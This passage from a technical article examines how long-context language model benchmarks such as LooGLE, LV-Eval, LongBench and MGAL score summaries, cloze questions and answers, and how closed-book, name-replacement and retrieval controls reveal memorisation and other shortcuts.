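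These grades don't show that summarising is easier for commercial models than answering long-dependency questions. Li and colleagues describe the grades as an "accuracy of over 80%" and conclude that the models handle summaries well, in contrast to the questions, but the two scores are on different scales. The 54.09 for questions is meant to be the percentage of answers that the judge accepted, while the 82.84 for summaries is an average grade. That grade is partly for grammar, which even a model that had read very little could get right, and it hardly changes when the model gets a much shorter version of the paper. Li and colleagues also didn't compare these grades with human ones.

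### LongBench Pro's three references

For LongBench Pro, Chen and colleagues do without a judge model and combine a semantic similarity score with ROUGE-L:

score = 0.5 × highest semantic similarity + 0.5 × highest ROUGE-L

Each maximum is over the three references, and the two can come from different ones. Suppose an output has these scores:

| Reference | Semantic similarity | ROUGE-L | Average |
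|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 |

The final score is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.575, which is higher than the output's average with any single reference. This is slightly generous, but the benefit of having three references outweighs that. A model doesn't lose points for focusing on the same events as reference B when reference A focuses on others.

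Equal weights don't give the two parts equal influence. If semantic similarity ranged only from 0.75 to 0.85 across models, while ROUGE-L ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, ROUGE-L would have twice as much effect on the ranking. Neither part checks facts, either. "The court ruled for the city" and "The court ruled against the city" differ by one word, so a summary that reverses the outcome of a case would probably lose very little of its score.

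Average scores on these summaries were below 55, which is hard to interpret without knowing what a good summary would score. Even an excellent summary will have a modest ROUGE-L, because its wording will differ from the reference's. A simple test would be to score each of the three references against the other two. If they averaged 60, a model with 55 would be doing very well. Chen and colleagues count a summary as correct when it scores above 0.65, but only to sort items by difficulty, and they don't explain why they chose that threshold.

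### When overlap and a judge disagree

*AcademicEval* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) has models write the abstract of a paper from its title and main text, without the conclusion. In one version of the task, the prompt also contains two other papers as examples, for a total of about 28,000 tokens. The judge, Mixtral-8x22B, compares the model's abstract with the real one, which is the reference. The model's score is the percentage of cases in which the judge prefers its abstract.

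| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judge prefers the model's abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Hermes 2 | 26.6 | 62.6 | 41.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.7 | 61.2 | 66.1% |
| Llama-3 70B with retrieval | 24.1 | 61.4 | 42.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 23.3 | 61.3 | 72.7% |
| Gemma 7B with retrieval | 23.1 | 60.1 | 12.7% |

Hermes has the highest score on both overlap measures, but the judge scores Qwen more than 30 points higher. Qwen and Gemma have nearly equal ROUGE-L scores, at 23.3 and 23.1, but their scores from the judge are 60 points apart. When added examples lengthened the prompt from about 9,000 to 28,000 tokens, Hermes's ROUGE-L rose from 26.1 to 26.6, while its score from the judge fell from 61.1% to 41.2%.

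ROUGE-L has a poor record on other summaries, but there are also reasons to doubt this judge. It rates novelty, feasibility, consistency, factual accuracy and academic style, but not completeness. Novelty is an odd criterion for a summary, which should report only what the paper contains. The judge also preferred Qwen's abstracts to the papers' own nearly three times out of four. Qwen may have written better abstracts, but it seems at least as likely that the judge prefers a certain polished style. Favouritism towards its own model family would not explain this well, since Hermes is based on Mixtral, like the judge, and Qwen is not.

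The overlap scores are no more reliable. In a further test, *AcademicEval* gave two models only the title of each paper. Llama-3 70B scored 18.8 on ROUGE-L, compared with 25.0 when it had the text, and Hermes scored 19.3 instead of 26.1. From the title alone, both models got about three-quarters of their usual ROUGE-L score and over 90% of their usual BERTScore. *AcademicEval* reasonably treats the drop as proof that the models rely on the text, but the drop also means that having the whole paper adds only 6 or 7 points of ROUGE-L. Hermes's lead of 3.3 points over Qwen could therefore reflect more content or just wording closer to a typical abstract. Splitting the real abstracts into claims and counting how many each system covers would help distinguish the two.

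## Scoring masked-name (cloze) questions

In 1953 Wilson Taylor introduced cloze questions, in which the reader restores missing words, to measure how readable a text is. Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, used them to test machine reading. They took news articles that came with bullet-point summaries and removed one name from a bullet point. The incomplete bullet point served as the question and the missing name as the reference answer, so nobody had to write any questions. *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a literature review, reports that the collection contains 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail.

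A model could often supply the missing word without reading the article. If a Daily Mail bullet point was about curing something, "cancer" was a good guess. Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced all names in the article and the question with codes, such as "ent212" for Jeremy Clarkson. The codes changed each time a program loaded the item, so a model could not learn anything about "ent212" from other articles.

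This method needs a program that decides which words refer to the same person or thing. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) explains that the same code replaced every linked word, so a wrong link could put the wrong person's code into a sentence. According to *Dataset for the First Evaluation on Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017), the codes were less useful than intended, and the automatically generated items contain many errors, including wrong links and ambiguous questions.

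### How LooGLE makes a cloze question

LooGLE's 2,880 cloze questions were also generated automatically, but they keep the real names. Li and colleagues made them from film and television scripts in four steps, each of which can introduce an error into the reference answer.

1. A program cuts the script into segments of varying length. A cut can separate a character's full name from scenes in which everyone uses a nickname, so the reference may be a form that is rare in the rest of the script.
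2. GPT-3.5 summarises each segment in at most 500 words, with an instruction to describe objective facts. If it attributes an action to the wrong character, that character becomes the "correct" answer.
3. BERT-large, an older language model, finds the names of people, places and organisations in the summary. It can pick out only part of a name, or mistake another kind of phrase for a place.
4. A program masks up to five of these names at random, whether or not the remaining text points to a single answer. If it masks both names in "Anna and Ben enter the hotel", either order is right, but the reference accepts only one.

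People reviewed LooGLE's short-dependency questions, but Li and colleagues describe no such review of the cloze questions.

The sample item in *LooGLE* is about a heist. One masked character hacks a GPS to delay Joey's arrival at a masked destination, and another masked character is the inside man. The reference answers are "Mary Beth", "the Big Buy" and "Duncan". The second is questionable. In the script Joey is "driving to the Big Buy", which sounds more like a deal than a place, and another scene takes place in a stadium. If the deal happens there, "the stadium" would be a reasonable answer, especially since the prompt defines each mask as a person, location or organisation.

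The model has to reply in JSON, with a name for each numbered mask. The example reply printed in the prompt has a misplaced quotation mark, which makes it invalid JSON. This may be only a typo in the paper, but if the models received the same text, one that copied the example's formatting could have produced an answer that a strict parser can't read.

### Exact and partial match

Suppose a question has *K* masks, and let *m*ₖ be 1 if the output's name for mask *k* matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. There are two ways to score the question:

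credit per mask = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*_K) / *K*

credit per question = 1 if every *m*ₖ is 1, otherwise 0

Li and colleagues report exact match and partial match, but they define partial match only as allowing "fuzzy matching". One simple version accepts an answer if either name contains the other. The table shows the results for the heist example under this version and under exact match before and after normalisation. In the SCROLLS scoring program, *exact match*, normalisation removes articles such as "the".

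| Output | Exact | Exact, normalised | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three names as in the reference | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| "Big Buy" without "the" | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| "Beth" for Mary Beth | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Mary Beth and Duncan swapped | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| No answer for Duncan | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If scoring is all-or-nothing for each question, every score below 3/3 becomes 0. Under strict exact match, a model that drops an article would then score as low as one that confuses the hacker with the inside man.

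The partial rule needs safeguards. In most programming languages an empty string counts as part of any string, so a blank answer would get full credit unless the program rejects it first. A model could also pass by listing the whole cast for every mask.

Another kind of fuzzy matching counts the single-character edits that turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer name

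*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025), a study of what models remember from novels, accepts a name if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.7. Under the formula above, "Big Buy" scores 0.64 against "the Big Buy" and is rejected, while "Joan" scores 0.75 against "John" and is accepted. A safer approach is to normalise the names and compare them with a list of accepted forms for each character. This would also accept a nickname such as "MB", which both fuzzy rules miss.

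Neither version of the LooGLE paper states whether credit is per mask or per question. The exact rule is in the scoring program in the public *LooGLE* repository. The published scores suggest credit per mask, because none of the five exact-match scores corresponds to a whole number of correct questions out of 2,880. For example, 66.03% would be 1,901.7 questions. However, Li and colleagues averaged several runs, which could also produce fractions.

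### Results from 2023

The scores below are history. The last row comes from the preprint.

| System | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 32,000-token window | 70.5% | 80.81% |
| GPT-4, 8,000-token window | 66.03% | 76.62% |
| LlamaIndex (retrieval) | 58.95% | 66.86% |
| GPT-3.5, 16,000-token window | 54.64% | 63.42% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.05% | 0.98% |

Both measures give the same ranking. For the top four systems, partial match is 8 to 11 points higher. Some of that difference must come from harmless variations such as missing articles, and some may come from wrong names that resemble the right ones.

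The ACL version gives no cloze scores for the open models because the models did not produce the required JSON. Leaving a score blank is less misleading than reporting ChatGLM2's 0.05%, which readers could mistake for a measure of reading comprehension. Neither a blank nor that score shows how many names the model could have restored in a simpler format.

GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries behind the cloze questions, but it trails the 8,000-token GPT-4 on them by 11 points. On the short-dependency questions, which it also drafted, it leads by 13. GPT-3.5 had the larger context window in both comparisons, so neither drafting the items nor having a larger window was enough to put it ahead on the cloze questions.

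Exact match also falls gradually as the source segment gets longer, although the trend becomes erratic above a length of 12,500, where there are few items. Li and colleagues conclude that names are harder to restore from longer texts. But every summary had the same 500-word limit, so summaries of longer segments were more compressed and probably gave fewer clues to each name. Keeping the question the same and adding other scenes around its segment would separate the effect of length from that of compression.

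### What a correct name can rest on besides reading

The 8,000-token GPT-4 did surprisingly well. The average script has 36,412 tokens, so only about a fifth of it would fit in the model's input, and even the shortest script was too long. Li and colleagues may have supplied only the segment each question came from, but the sample item seems to include the whole script. If the model instead received truncated scripts and restored every name whose source segment was in its input, it must also have restored roughly half of the names whose segments were missing. Main characters appear in many scenes, so the model could have found some of these names by reading other parts of the script, but it would have needed a shortcut for the rest.

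One shortcut is to guess the most frequent character. This could work quite often within a single film script, where a few leads do most of what a summary mentions, but it works badly across many books. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) masked one name in each of 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name in the set, was right only 0.6% of the time.

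The question itself can also reveal the answer. Chang and colleagues used passages of 40 to 60 tokens with no other names, and one of the researchers, guessing from the passages alone, got none right. LooGLE's summaries can be much longer and leave other names visible. The heist question mentions Joey, Conrad and Mike Miller, so a model that knows the cast can rule them out. The Who-did-What dataset, which *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (2016) describes, takes each question from a second article about the same events. This should make it harder to find the answer by matching phrases, but it doesn't stop a model from ruling out names.

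The third shortcut is memory of the work. GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% in the first Harry Potter novel, but averaged only 3.3% on a sample of bestsellers. Since the passages gave almost no clues, the high scores must come mainly from memory. Alice is also the answer to many of the questions about her book, so a model that recognises the book can just answer "Alice". Srivastava and colleagues balanced the names to prevent this. With balanced names, GPT-4o restored 38.6% of the names in English passages from 20 well-known books, while the models they tested scored close to zero on books published in 2024. GPT-4o could also give the title and author for 92.3% of the English passages, so recognising a work is much easier than recalling who is in a particular sentence.

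In 2023, LooGLE's scripts were recent enough to give some protection against models answering from memory, although a sequel or adaptation could still have familiar characters. By 2026, a new model may well have been trained on the scripts, or on plot summaries that resemble LooGLE's questions.

A tester can measure each shortcut with its own baseline:

| Shortcut | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Most frequent character | Fill each person mask with the script's most frequent name that is not already in the question |
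| Clues in the question | Give the model the question and an alphabetical list of the script's names, but not the script |
| Memory of the work | Rename the characters in both script and question, then compare the score with the original one |

Ordinary substitute names are better than codes for the last test, because text full of codes may be harder to read for other reasons. Li and colleagues report none of these baselines, so we can't tell how much of the 70.5% came from reading.

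### Restoring sentences and paragraphs

In newer tests, models must restore longer pieces of text. For *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from LooGLE's, removed sentences and paragraphs from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. They tested twelve models from 2025.

In the sentence task, the model fills nine or twelve blanks from a list of the missing sentences plus one or two false ones. Random guessing would get 7% to 10% right, and the models averaged 21%. Putting a correct sentence in the wrong blank usually loses two points, much as swapping two names does.

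Leaving blanks empty affects the ranking. In English, Mistral Small 3.2 got 40.6% right and Grok 4 got 29.2%, but Grok left 31.4% of the blanks empty and Mistral only 4.3%. Of the blanks they filled, both got about 42% right. Grok may have skipped the harder ones, so this doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

In the paragraph task, the model must write the missing text itself. GPT-4 chose paragraphs whose content a reader could infer from the surrounding text and that had a clear role, such as introducing a topic or drawing a conclusion. Two people checked each item. The average ROUGE-L score was only 15.1. GPT-5 scored 14.5, slightly below the much smaller Gemma 3 27B at 14.7.

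The Russian scores look faulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.9 in Russian and between 15.8 and 20.8 in the other five languages, yet its Russian summaries scored 21.0. The low score is more likely due to a problem with the Russian items or their scoring than to an inability to write Russian paragraphs.

Three judge models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4) also scored each paragraph. They received the original paragraph and its neighbours and gave up to 20 points for each of five qualities.

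| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the topic and claims of the original | 4.7 |
| Fitting the neighbouring paragraphs | 10.9 |
| Getting names, dates and numbers right | 4.9 |
| Following the instructions | 5.7 |
| Using the required format | 19.95 |
| Total | 46.1 |

Format accounts for 43% of the average total, although the models' format scores hardly differ. Without format, the models averaged 26.1 out of 80. The low scores for facts are also hard to interpret, because a missing paragraph may contain a date or figure that appears nowhere else in the report. Human scores on the same task would show how much of each paragraph can be recovered, but *MGAL* doesn't report any.

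People also graded the models' paragraphs in English and Chinese, and the reported correlation between their scores and the judges' was 0.87. That figure compares the average score for each quality, so it mostly reflects agreement that models are better at format than at facts. Across the twelve models, the correlation between people's and judges' total scores is only about 0.43. People ranked DeepSeek V3.1 first, while the judges ranked it eighth. The judges' top two were Gemini and Grok, both also judges, which people ranked fifth and sixth. Favouritism is one possible reason, but GPT-5, the third judge, did worse with the judges than with people. Some of the disagreement may come from the four languages that people did not grade. The published scores probably also contain an error, since Mistral Small and Qwen3-30B have identical judge scores on all five qualities.

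## Checking that a score depends on reading the document

Shortcuts that help a model with masked names, such as memory and guessing, can also help it with other kinds of answer. To find out how much of a score comes from reading, testers repeat the test with the document removed, cut, altered or reduced to a few passages. They keep the model and the scoring rule the same, so any change in the score comes from the change in the text.

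### Removing the document

Yuan and colleagues asked three open models 124 LV-Eval questions without giving them any text to read. The questions come from two older collections based on Wikipedia, and each question takes more than one fact to answer. Yi-6B-200k scored 16.11 on the original questions and 6.06 after annotators replaced names and phrases in the questions and reference answers. The table also gives scores with documents of about 16,000 words, which contain some deliberately misleading facts.

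| Model | No text, original names | No text, replaced | With text, original names | With text, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 3.52 | 2.43 | 6.29 | 3.99 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 12.24 | 4.96 | 27.06 | 16.98 |
| Yi-6B-200k | 16.11 | 6.06 | 33.32 | 23.55 |

Giving Yi the text raised its score by 17.2 points with the original names and 17.5 with the replacements. Replacing the names lowered its score by about 10 points whether or not it had the text, which suggests that about 10 of its 33 points came from memory. For ChatGLM3, the gain from the text fell from 14.8 to 12.0 points, so the replacements may also have made the documents slightly harder to read.

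A model can score lower with a document than it does on the closed-book baseline. When Yuan and colleagues gave Yi 256,000 words of text with replaced names, it scored 2.01, compared with 6.06 when it had no text. Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with the document can therefore give a negative number, so comparing the two runs question by question is safer. A question that the model answers correctly in both runs provides no evidence that it read the document.

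Even without the documents, a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 50.1% on LongBench v2 with the documents and 33.1% without them. With four options, a model that can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. Under that assumption, GPT-4o could answer about 33% of the questions without guessing when it had the documents and 11% when it didn't, so about a third of the answers it didn't guess did not depend on the documents. Its score depended least on the text for questions about single documents, where it scored 48.6% with the text and 40.0% without.

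The prompt affects the baseline too. In its closed-book test, *GACC-Bench* (2026) prompts the model to answer from its existing knowledge. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a test of memory for past work on websites, prompts the model to answer "UNKNOWN" instead of guessing. A model that has partly memorized an answer will give it under the first prompt but may answer "UNKNOWN" under the second. Since the model can use partly memorized answers in the main test, the first prompt gives a better estimate of how much memorization could help.

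### Why recent documents stop protecting a benchmark

LooGLE mainly uses documents from 2022 or later to keep models from answering from memory. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, credits LooGLE and the BAMBOO benchmark with introducing this approach. It worked reasonably well for models whose training data ended in 2021, but a model released in 2026 has probably trained on several years of later text. That text may include LooGLE's documents and even its questions, which have been public since 2023. Li and colleagues suggest rebuilding the benchmark with newer documents, possibly every year. This would restore the protection for a while, but scores from different years would no longer be directly comparable.

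A new document can also contain old facts. GPT-4 did not need a 2022 article to answer LooGLE's sample question about the Age of Enlightenment. More generally, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) notes that a model's broad knowledge can cover the facts a question needs even if the benchmark never appeared in its training data. Standard contamination checks cannot detect this because they look mainly for text shared by the benchmark and the training data. They also miss contaminated text that has been paraphrased, according to research cited in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). That paper favours generating documents from a known set of facts, which gives much better protection but produces less natural texts.

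Contamination may affect even particularly long texts, though the survey also reports a dissenting view that it may not. A model is unlikely to remember every detail of a novel, but a question usually concerns one fact, which may appear in a plot summary or a fan discussion. To build *SagaScale*, researchers asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about well-known novels without supplying the novels. They dropped every question that any of the four got right. The full process reduced 11,584 question-answer pairs to 1,124, mostly through this step.

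### Closed-book results for newer models

Models from 2025 still get substantial closed-book scores on older question sets. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models without context on three sets that LongBench includes. On HotpotQA, Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, matched the reference answer exactly on 37% of questions, and the older GPT-4o on 41%. On MuSiQue, whose questions link their facts more tightly, Llama 4 Maverick scored 13% and GPT-4o 27%.

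A model can get nearly all of its score without reading the document. *Memorilla* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 25.64% on short-answer questions from a personalisation test when given no text, and that giving it the full text changed the score by no more than about three points. The text did contain useful information, since a method that compresses it into a small memory raised the score to 44.60%. Someone who saw only the full-text score might have thought the model was finding about a quarter of the answers in the text.

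Recent leading models scored at most 14.1% on LongMemEval-V2 when they were not given the history. The instruction to answer "UNKNOWN" probably lowered these scores, but the questions are also about particular installations of websites, and a model has few ways of knowing what happened on a private copy of a website.

Removing questions that models can answer from memory improves a benchmark but makes its closed-book baseline harder to interpret. *RECON* (2026) had three models attempt 1,604 questions without the text and removed the 190 (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. The same models will therefore do badly without the text on the remaining 1,414, and *RECON* acknowledges that their closed-book score is biased downward. SagaScale's best closed-book score, 11.7%, was also measured after similar filtering. Testers should rerun the baseline for each new model, because a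 later model may remember facts that the filtering models did not.

Even a fresh closed-book run can miss some use of memory, because it leaves out the document's entries and a model may recognise a dataset only when it sees them. *LCM* (2026) reports results on OOLONG, a test in which a model must go through many entries and combine them. The reasoning traces of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes recognised the underlying data and gave the right answer without working through the entries.

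### Shortening the document

Shortening a document tests whether a task needs all of it. *LooGLE* cut documents to four lengths, keeping the beginning and end each time, and gave them to the 32,000-token version of GPT-4. Another GPT-4 model scored the summaries and the answers to long-dependency questions.

| Input length | Summaries | Long-dependency questions |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 82.84 | 54.65 |
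| 24,000 tokens | 83.15 | 50.61 |
| 16,000 tokens | 82.82 | 47.55 |
| 8,000 tokens | 82.75 | 38.34 |

The average paper has about 21,000 tokens, so an 8,000-token limit cut more than half of a typical paper, but the model's summary score did not change. The LooGLE paper attributes this to the introduction and conclusion, which contain a paper's main points and which the cut preserves. This is plausible because an abstract covers much the same ground. But the grade partly reflects fluency and grammar, which could also explain the unchanged score. Giving the model 8,000 tokens from the middle of each paper would help to separate the two explanations. If the score stayed near 83, the grade would be measuring mostly style. Either way, this summary score is poor evidence that a model can read a long paper.

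The long-dependency questions need more of the text, since the score fell by 16 points. LooGLE's totals for these questions conflict with its scores by question type, so the trend is more reliable than the exact scores. Yet the model kept 70% of its score with roughly a quarter of an average document. Some questions may have had all their evidence near the beginning or end, and the model may have answered others from memory or by guessing. A closed-book run on the same questions would show how much of the 38.34 depended on having any text, but LooGLE does not report one.

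A flat score can also mean that the model fails to use the extra text. In *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), which combines conversations with long documents, raising the input from 4,096 to 60,000 tokens increased F1 only from 0.317 to 0.323. On questions about the documents alone, F1 fell from 0.339 to 0.318. The paper attributes this to models neglecting material deep inside a long input. The results fit that explanation, but they would be similar if most of the answers were in the first 4,096 tokens. Testing the model on only the relevant passages would help distinguish between these explanations.

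### Changing names and facts

For LV-Eval, annotators chose names or phrases in a question and its answer, wrote substitutes, applied them throughout the document, and checked the result for contradictions. The paper's example replaces Albert Einstein with David Beckham and asks who is regarded as a founder of modern physics, so a model that answers "Albert Einstein" did not take its answer from the document.

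The method works especially well in one of LV-Eval's simplest tests. For each text length, Yuan and colleagues hid the same English fact at 200 evenly spaced positions in turn and asked the same question each time. Both models in the table have 32,000-token windows, so at 256,000 words they receive the fact in at most about an eighth of the trials.

| Model and version | 16,000 words | 64,000 words | 256,000 words |
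|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, original | 100 | 49.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, replaced | 100 | 49.5 | 13.0 |
| LongChat-7B, original | 65.5 | 64.0 | 85.8 |
| LongChat-7B, replaced | 42.3 | 11.1 | 7.0 |

ChatGLM3's scores were about what you would expect from the size of its window, with or without the replacements. On the longest texts, LongChat usually could not see the fact, yet it scored 85.8 with the original names and 7.0 once they changed. It must have been answering mainly from memory. A tester with only the original version would have concluded that LongChat was by far the better reader of very long texts.

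Replacing names did not always lower scores. Yuan and colleagues write that it caused a notable drop on three sets of questions. But on one of them, a Chinese set, ChatGLM3 scored 44.80 before the replacement and 44.90 after it at the shortest length. Annotators had already removed questions from this set that a model could answer with common knowledge, so there may have been few left that it could answer from memory.

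A drop in score can have causes other than memory. A model may resist a statement that contradicts what it has learned, and a long text seems to make this worse. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that models facing such contradictions become steadily more likely to answer from memory as the context grows. Fang and colleagues rewrote the evidence for 61% to 81% of the questions in four sets so that it contradicted what models had learned, and DeepSeek-V3's performance on HotpotQA fell by 30%. Scores fell less when they substituted random alternative answers. The size of the drop therefore depends on the substitutes as well as on how much the model had memorised. Ordinary, plausible names are the safest choice for measuring memory.

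Fang and colleagues also changed the questions but not the documents, with less convincing results. In one test they altered each question so that its original answer should no longer be correct. Claude 3 Haiku still gave that answer to 40% of the HotpotQA questions. The researchers interpret this as reliance on memory, but the original answer was still in the document, so careless reading of the question would produce the same error. In another test they only rephrased the questions. Qwen3-8B dropped from 83% to 50% on one set, while Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. Memorisation might explain the drop but not the rise. Some of the score changes probably come from differences in wording or from chance.

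### Adding misleading facts and moving the evidence

A model that only searches for familiar words can answer correctly as long as nothing else in the document resembles the evidence. A tester can check for this by adding statements that are similar to the evidence but do not contradict it. For the Picardo question, the tester could insert a sentence about a different architect who restored buildings with a different historian. The reference answer stays correct, but a model that matches on "restoration" and "architect" may give the wrong name.

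In LV-Eval, GPT-4 wrote two such statements for each question, annotators resolved any conflicts with the original text, and a program inserted them at random positions. On a set of English questions with 16,000-word documents, ChatGLM3's score fell from 41.46 to 31.97. The other five models lost between 0.47 and 4.89 points, but none of them had scored above 21 before the change, so their scores had less room to fall.

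The added facts made no consistent difference on the questions in the first table. With the original names, ChatGLM3 dropped from 28.48 to 27.06 at 16,000 words but rose from 21.96 to 24.75 at 32,000, while Yi rose from 30.71 to 33.32 at 16,000. One possibility is that these questions require several linked facts, so a single similar statement is less likely to mislead a model. Another is that a model that has memorized the answer may be unaffected by the insertions. But Yi's score barely changed at 16,000 words even with the names replaced (23.84 to 23.55), so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Testers should check that the added facts mislead at least some other models before concluding that a model resists distraction.

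Moving the evidence tests whether a model reads all parts of a document equally well. The tester places the same passage at the start, in the middle and near the end, and compares the scores. The whole document has to fit in the context window, or the program may cut out the evidence. Passages that depend on their surroundings are hard to move, since a sentence beginning "Two years later" may change its meaning. This test therefore suits inserted facts better than LooGLE's questions about the plot of a script.

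### Supplying only retrieved passages or only the evidence

A wrong answer about a long document may come from missing the evidence or from misusing it. To investigate, a tester can give the model only the passages that a search program finds. In LooGLE, the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 scored 54.09 on long-dependency questions with the document and 28.25 with retrieved passages. The search had evidently left out something needed to answer the questions.

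Bai and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen2.5-72B on LongBench v2. It scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved passages than with a full 128,000-token input. Since most of the retrieved text was already in the full input, the extra text must have made it harder for the model to answer. GPT-4o scored 0.6 points higher with the full input than its best result with retrieval.

Search often finds only part of the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues tested search on questions about news articles, where each question needed two to four facts. The ten best-matching passages included at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. Similarly, for a question like the one about Picardo's projects, a search might find the hotels and miss the riding arena. On SagaScale, models given the full text scored on average 10.9 points higher than with a single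 search, and 4.4 points higher than when they could search repeatedly. This comparison covers only novels that fit in a model's window.

A tester can remove the search problem by giving the model only the passages that the annotators marked. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) compares this with a closed-book run. All the models did much better with the supporting documents, but their scores still generally fell as the number of reasoning steps increased. Input length cannot be the main cause of that fall, because the models had little irrelevant text to search.

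Suppose a model scores 20 with no text, 50 with the full document and 80 with only the evidence. The full document adds 30 points over no text, but the model scores 30 points lower with it than with the evidence alone. That gap reflects more than a failure to find the passages. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell as inputs grew, even when models had perfect retrieval. The 20 points the model still misses with only the evidence reflect failures of reasoning, wrong reference answers or grading errors.

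Supplying the evidence can also remove part of the task that the question is meant to test. In LooGLE's question about the turning point in Barcelona's expansion, a model that receives only the passage about the demolition of the walls does not have to compare that event with others in the document. For questions like this, the evidence-only score will overstate how well the model can reason about the document.

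### Separating long-text ability from general ability

A strong model may lead on long documents simply because it is better at answering questions. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, try to remove this advantage by comparing each model with its own performance on short texts. They place a relevant article among other articles to reach the required length, and drop questions that a model can answer without the text. A model's base ability *B* is its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. If *S*_l is its score at a longer length *l*, the measure, called LongScore, is

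LongScore at length *l* = (*S*_l − *B*) / *B*

They also apply LongScore to published results from Ruler, a synthetic test, using the score at 4,000 tokens as *B*. Llama-3.1-70B scored 96.5 at that length and 66.6 at 128,000 tokens, so its LongScore is (66.6 − 96.5)/96.5, or −31%. Yi-34B went from 93.3 to 77.3, a LongScore of −17%, so by this measure it handles long inputs better.

On their own benchmark, the two kinds of score give quite different rankings:

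| Model | Base ability | Average, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B comes first on average score and last on LongScore. Its developers built it for 32,000 tokens, and Yang and colleagues extended its context window to 128,000, so a large drop is not surprising. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B comes second on LongScore with half Qwen2.5-14B's average score. Someone choosing a model to read contracts should still prefer the one that gives more correct answers. LongScore is more useful to a developer checking whether a method of extending the context window worked.

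LongScore becomes unreliable when *B* is low, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If a model answers 4 of 100 short-text questions correctly and 3 of 100 long-text ones, a difference of one question gives it a LongScore of −25%. Guessing can also hide a complete failure. If a model scores 30% on short texts in a four-option test and 25% on long ones, it does no better than chance on the long texts, yet its LongScore is only −17%. A tester can correct for this by dividing by *B* − *F* instead of *B*, where *F* is the score from guessing or the closed-book baseline. The second model's score then becomes −100%, but the corrected measure is even less stable when *B* is close to *F*.

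If two models both score 99 on short texts, one may still be much better at reasoning, because the questions are too easy to show the difference. Long texts may make the questions hard enough for it to appear, and LongScore will then count it as a difference in long-text ability. Harder short-text questions would make the comparison fairer.

Yang and colleagues say LongScore has the advantage of separating methods more clearly than plain averages do. For two ways of extending a context window, PI and NTK, the averages are 13.87 and 15.83, while the LongScores are −27.68% and −18.40%. But dividing by a base of about 19 and converting to a percentage makes any difference about five times larger, including differences due to chance. A single figure also hides that PI scored higher than NTK at four of the five lengths but fell to 0.44 at the longest. A graph of the scores at every length would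 be more informative than either the plain average or LongScore.

### What passing every control would show

If a model scores almost nothing without the document, follows changed names, ignores misleading facts, and finds the evidence wherever it appears, then memory, guessing and simple word matching are poor explanations for its score. On a behavioural view, understanding a document means being able to use it correctly across a wide range of questions and changes, which is roughly how teachers judge whether students have understood a book. By that standard, these results provide most of the evidence of understanding a test could offer, and the controls improve the test by widening the range.

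Critics object that different processes can produce the same answers, and that understanding depends on the process. A control rules out only shortcuts that someone has thought of. Banerjee and colleagues found that correct answers can conceal differences in process. They asked models to cite the lines that supported each answer, and planted a fact that contradicted common knowledge. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered most questions correctly, but less often combined a correct answer with the right lines. Banerjee and colleagues point out that even correct citations don't guarantee that the model reasoned from them.

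A defender of the behavioural view can accept this result, because asking for citations is itself a test of behaviour, and it revealed a weakness that was not visible from the answers alone. The critics' objection is harder to answer when a model passes every such test. They would still want to know how the model produces its answers, and comparing scores under different inputs gives only indirect evidence about that.

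## Combining task scores and stating their uncertainty

Most benchmarks with several tasks combine the task scores into one overall score, usually by taking the plain average. The tasks on which models' scores differ most have the most influence on the ranking, even though every task has the same weight in the average. The size of these differences depends partly on the metric.

Suppose model A does slightly better than model B on two kinds of question. On summaries, A gets the scores that Llama-3.1-8B got on HELMET's legal cases, and B gets GPT-4o's.

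| Task and metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, accuracy | 74 | 70 |
| Short answers, token F1 | 58 | 56 |
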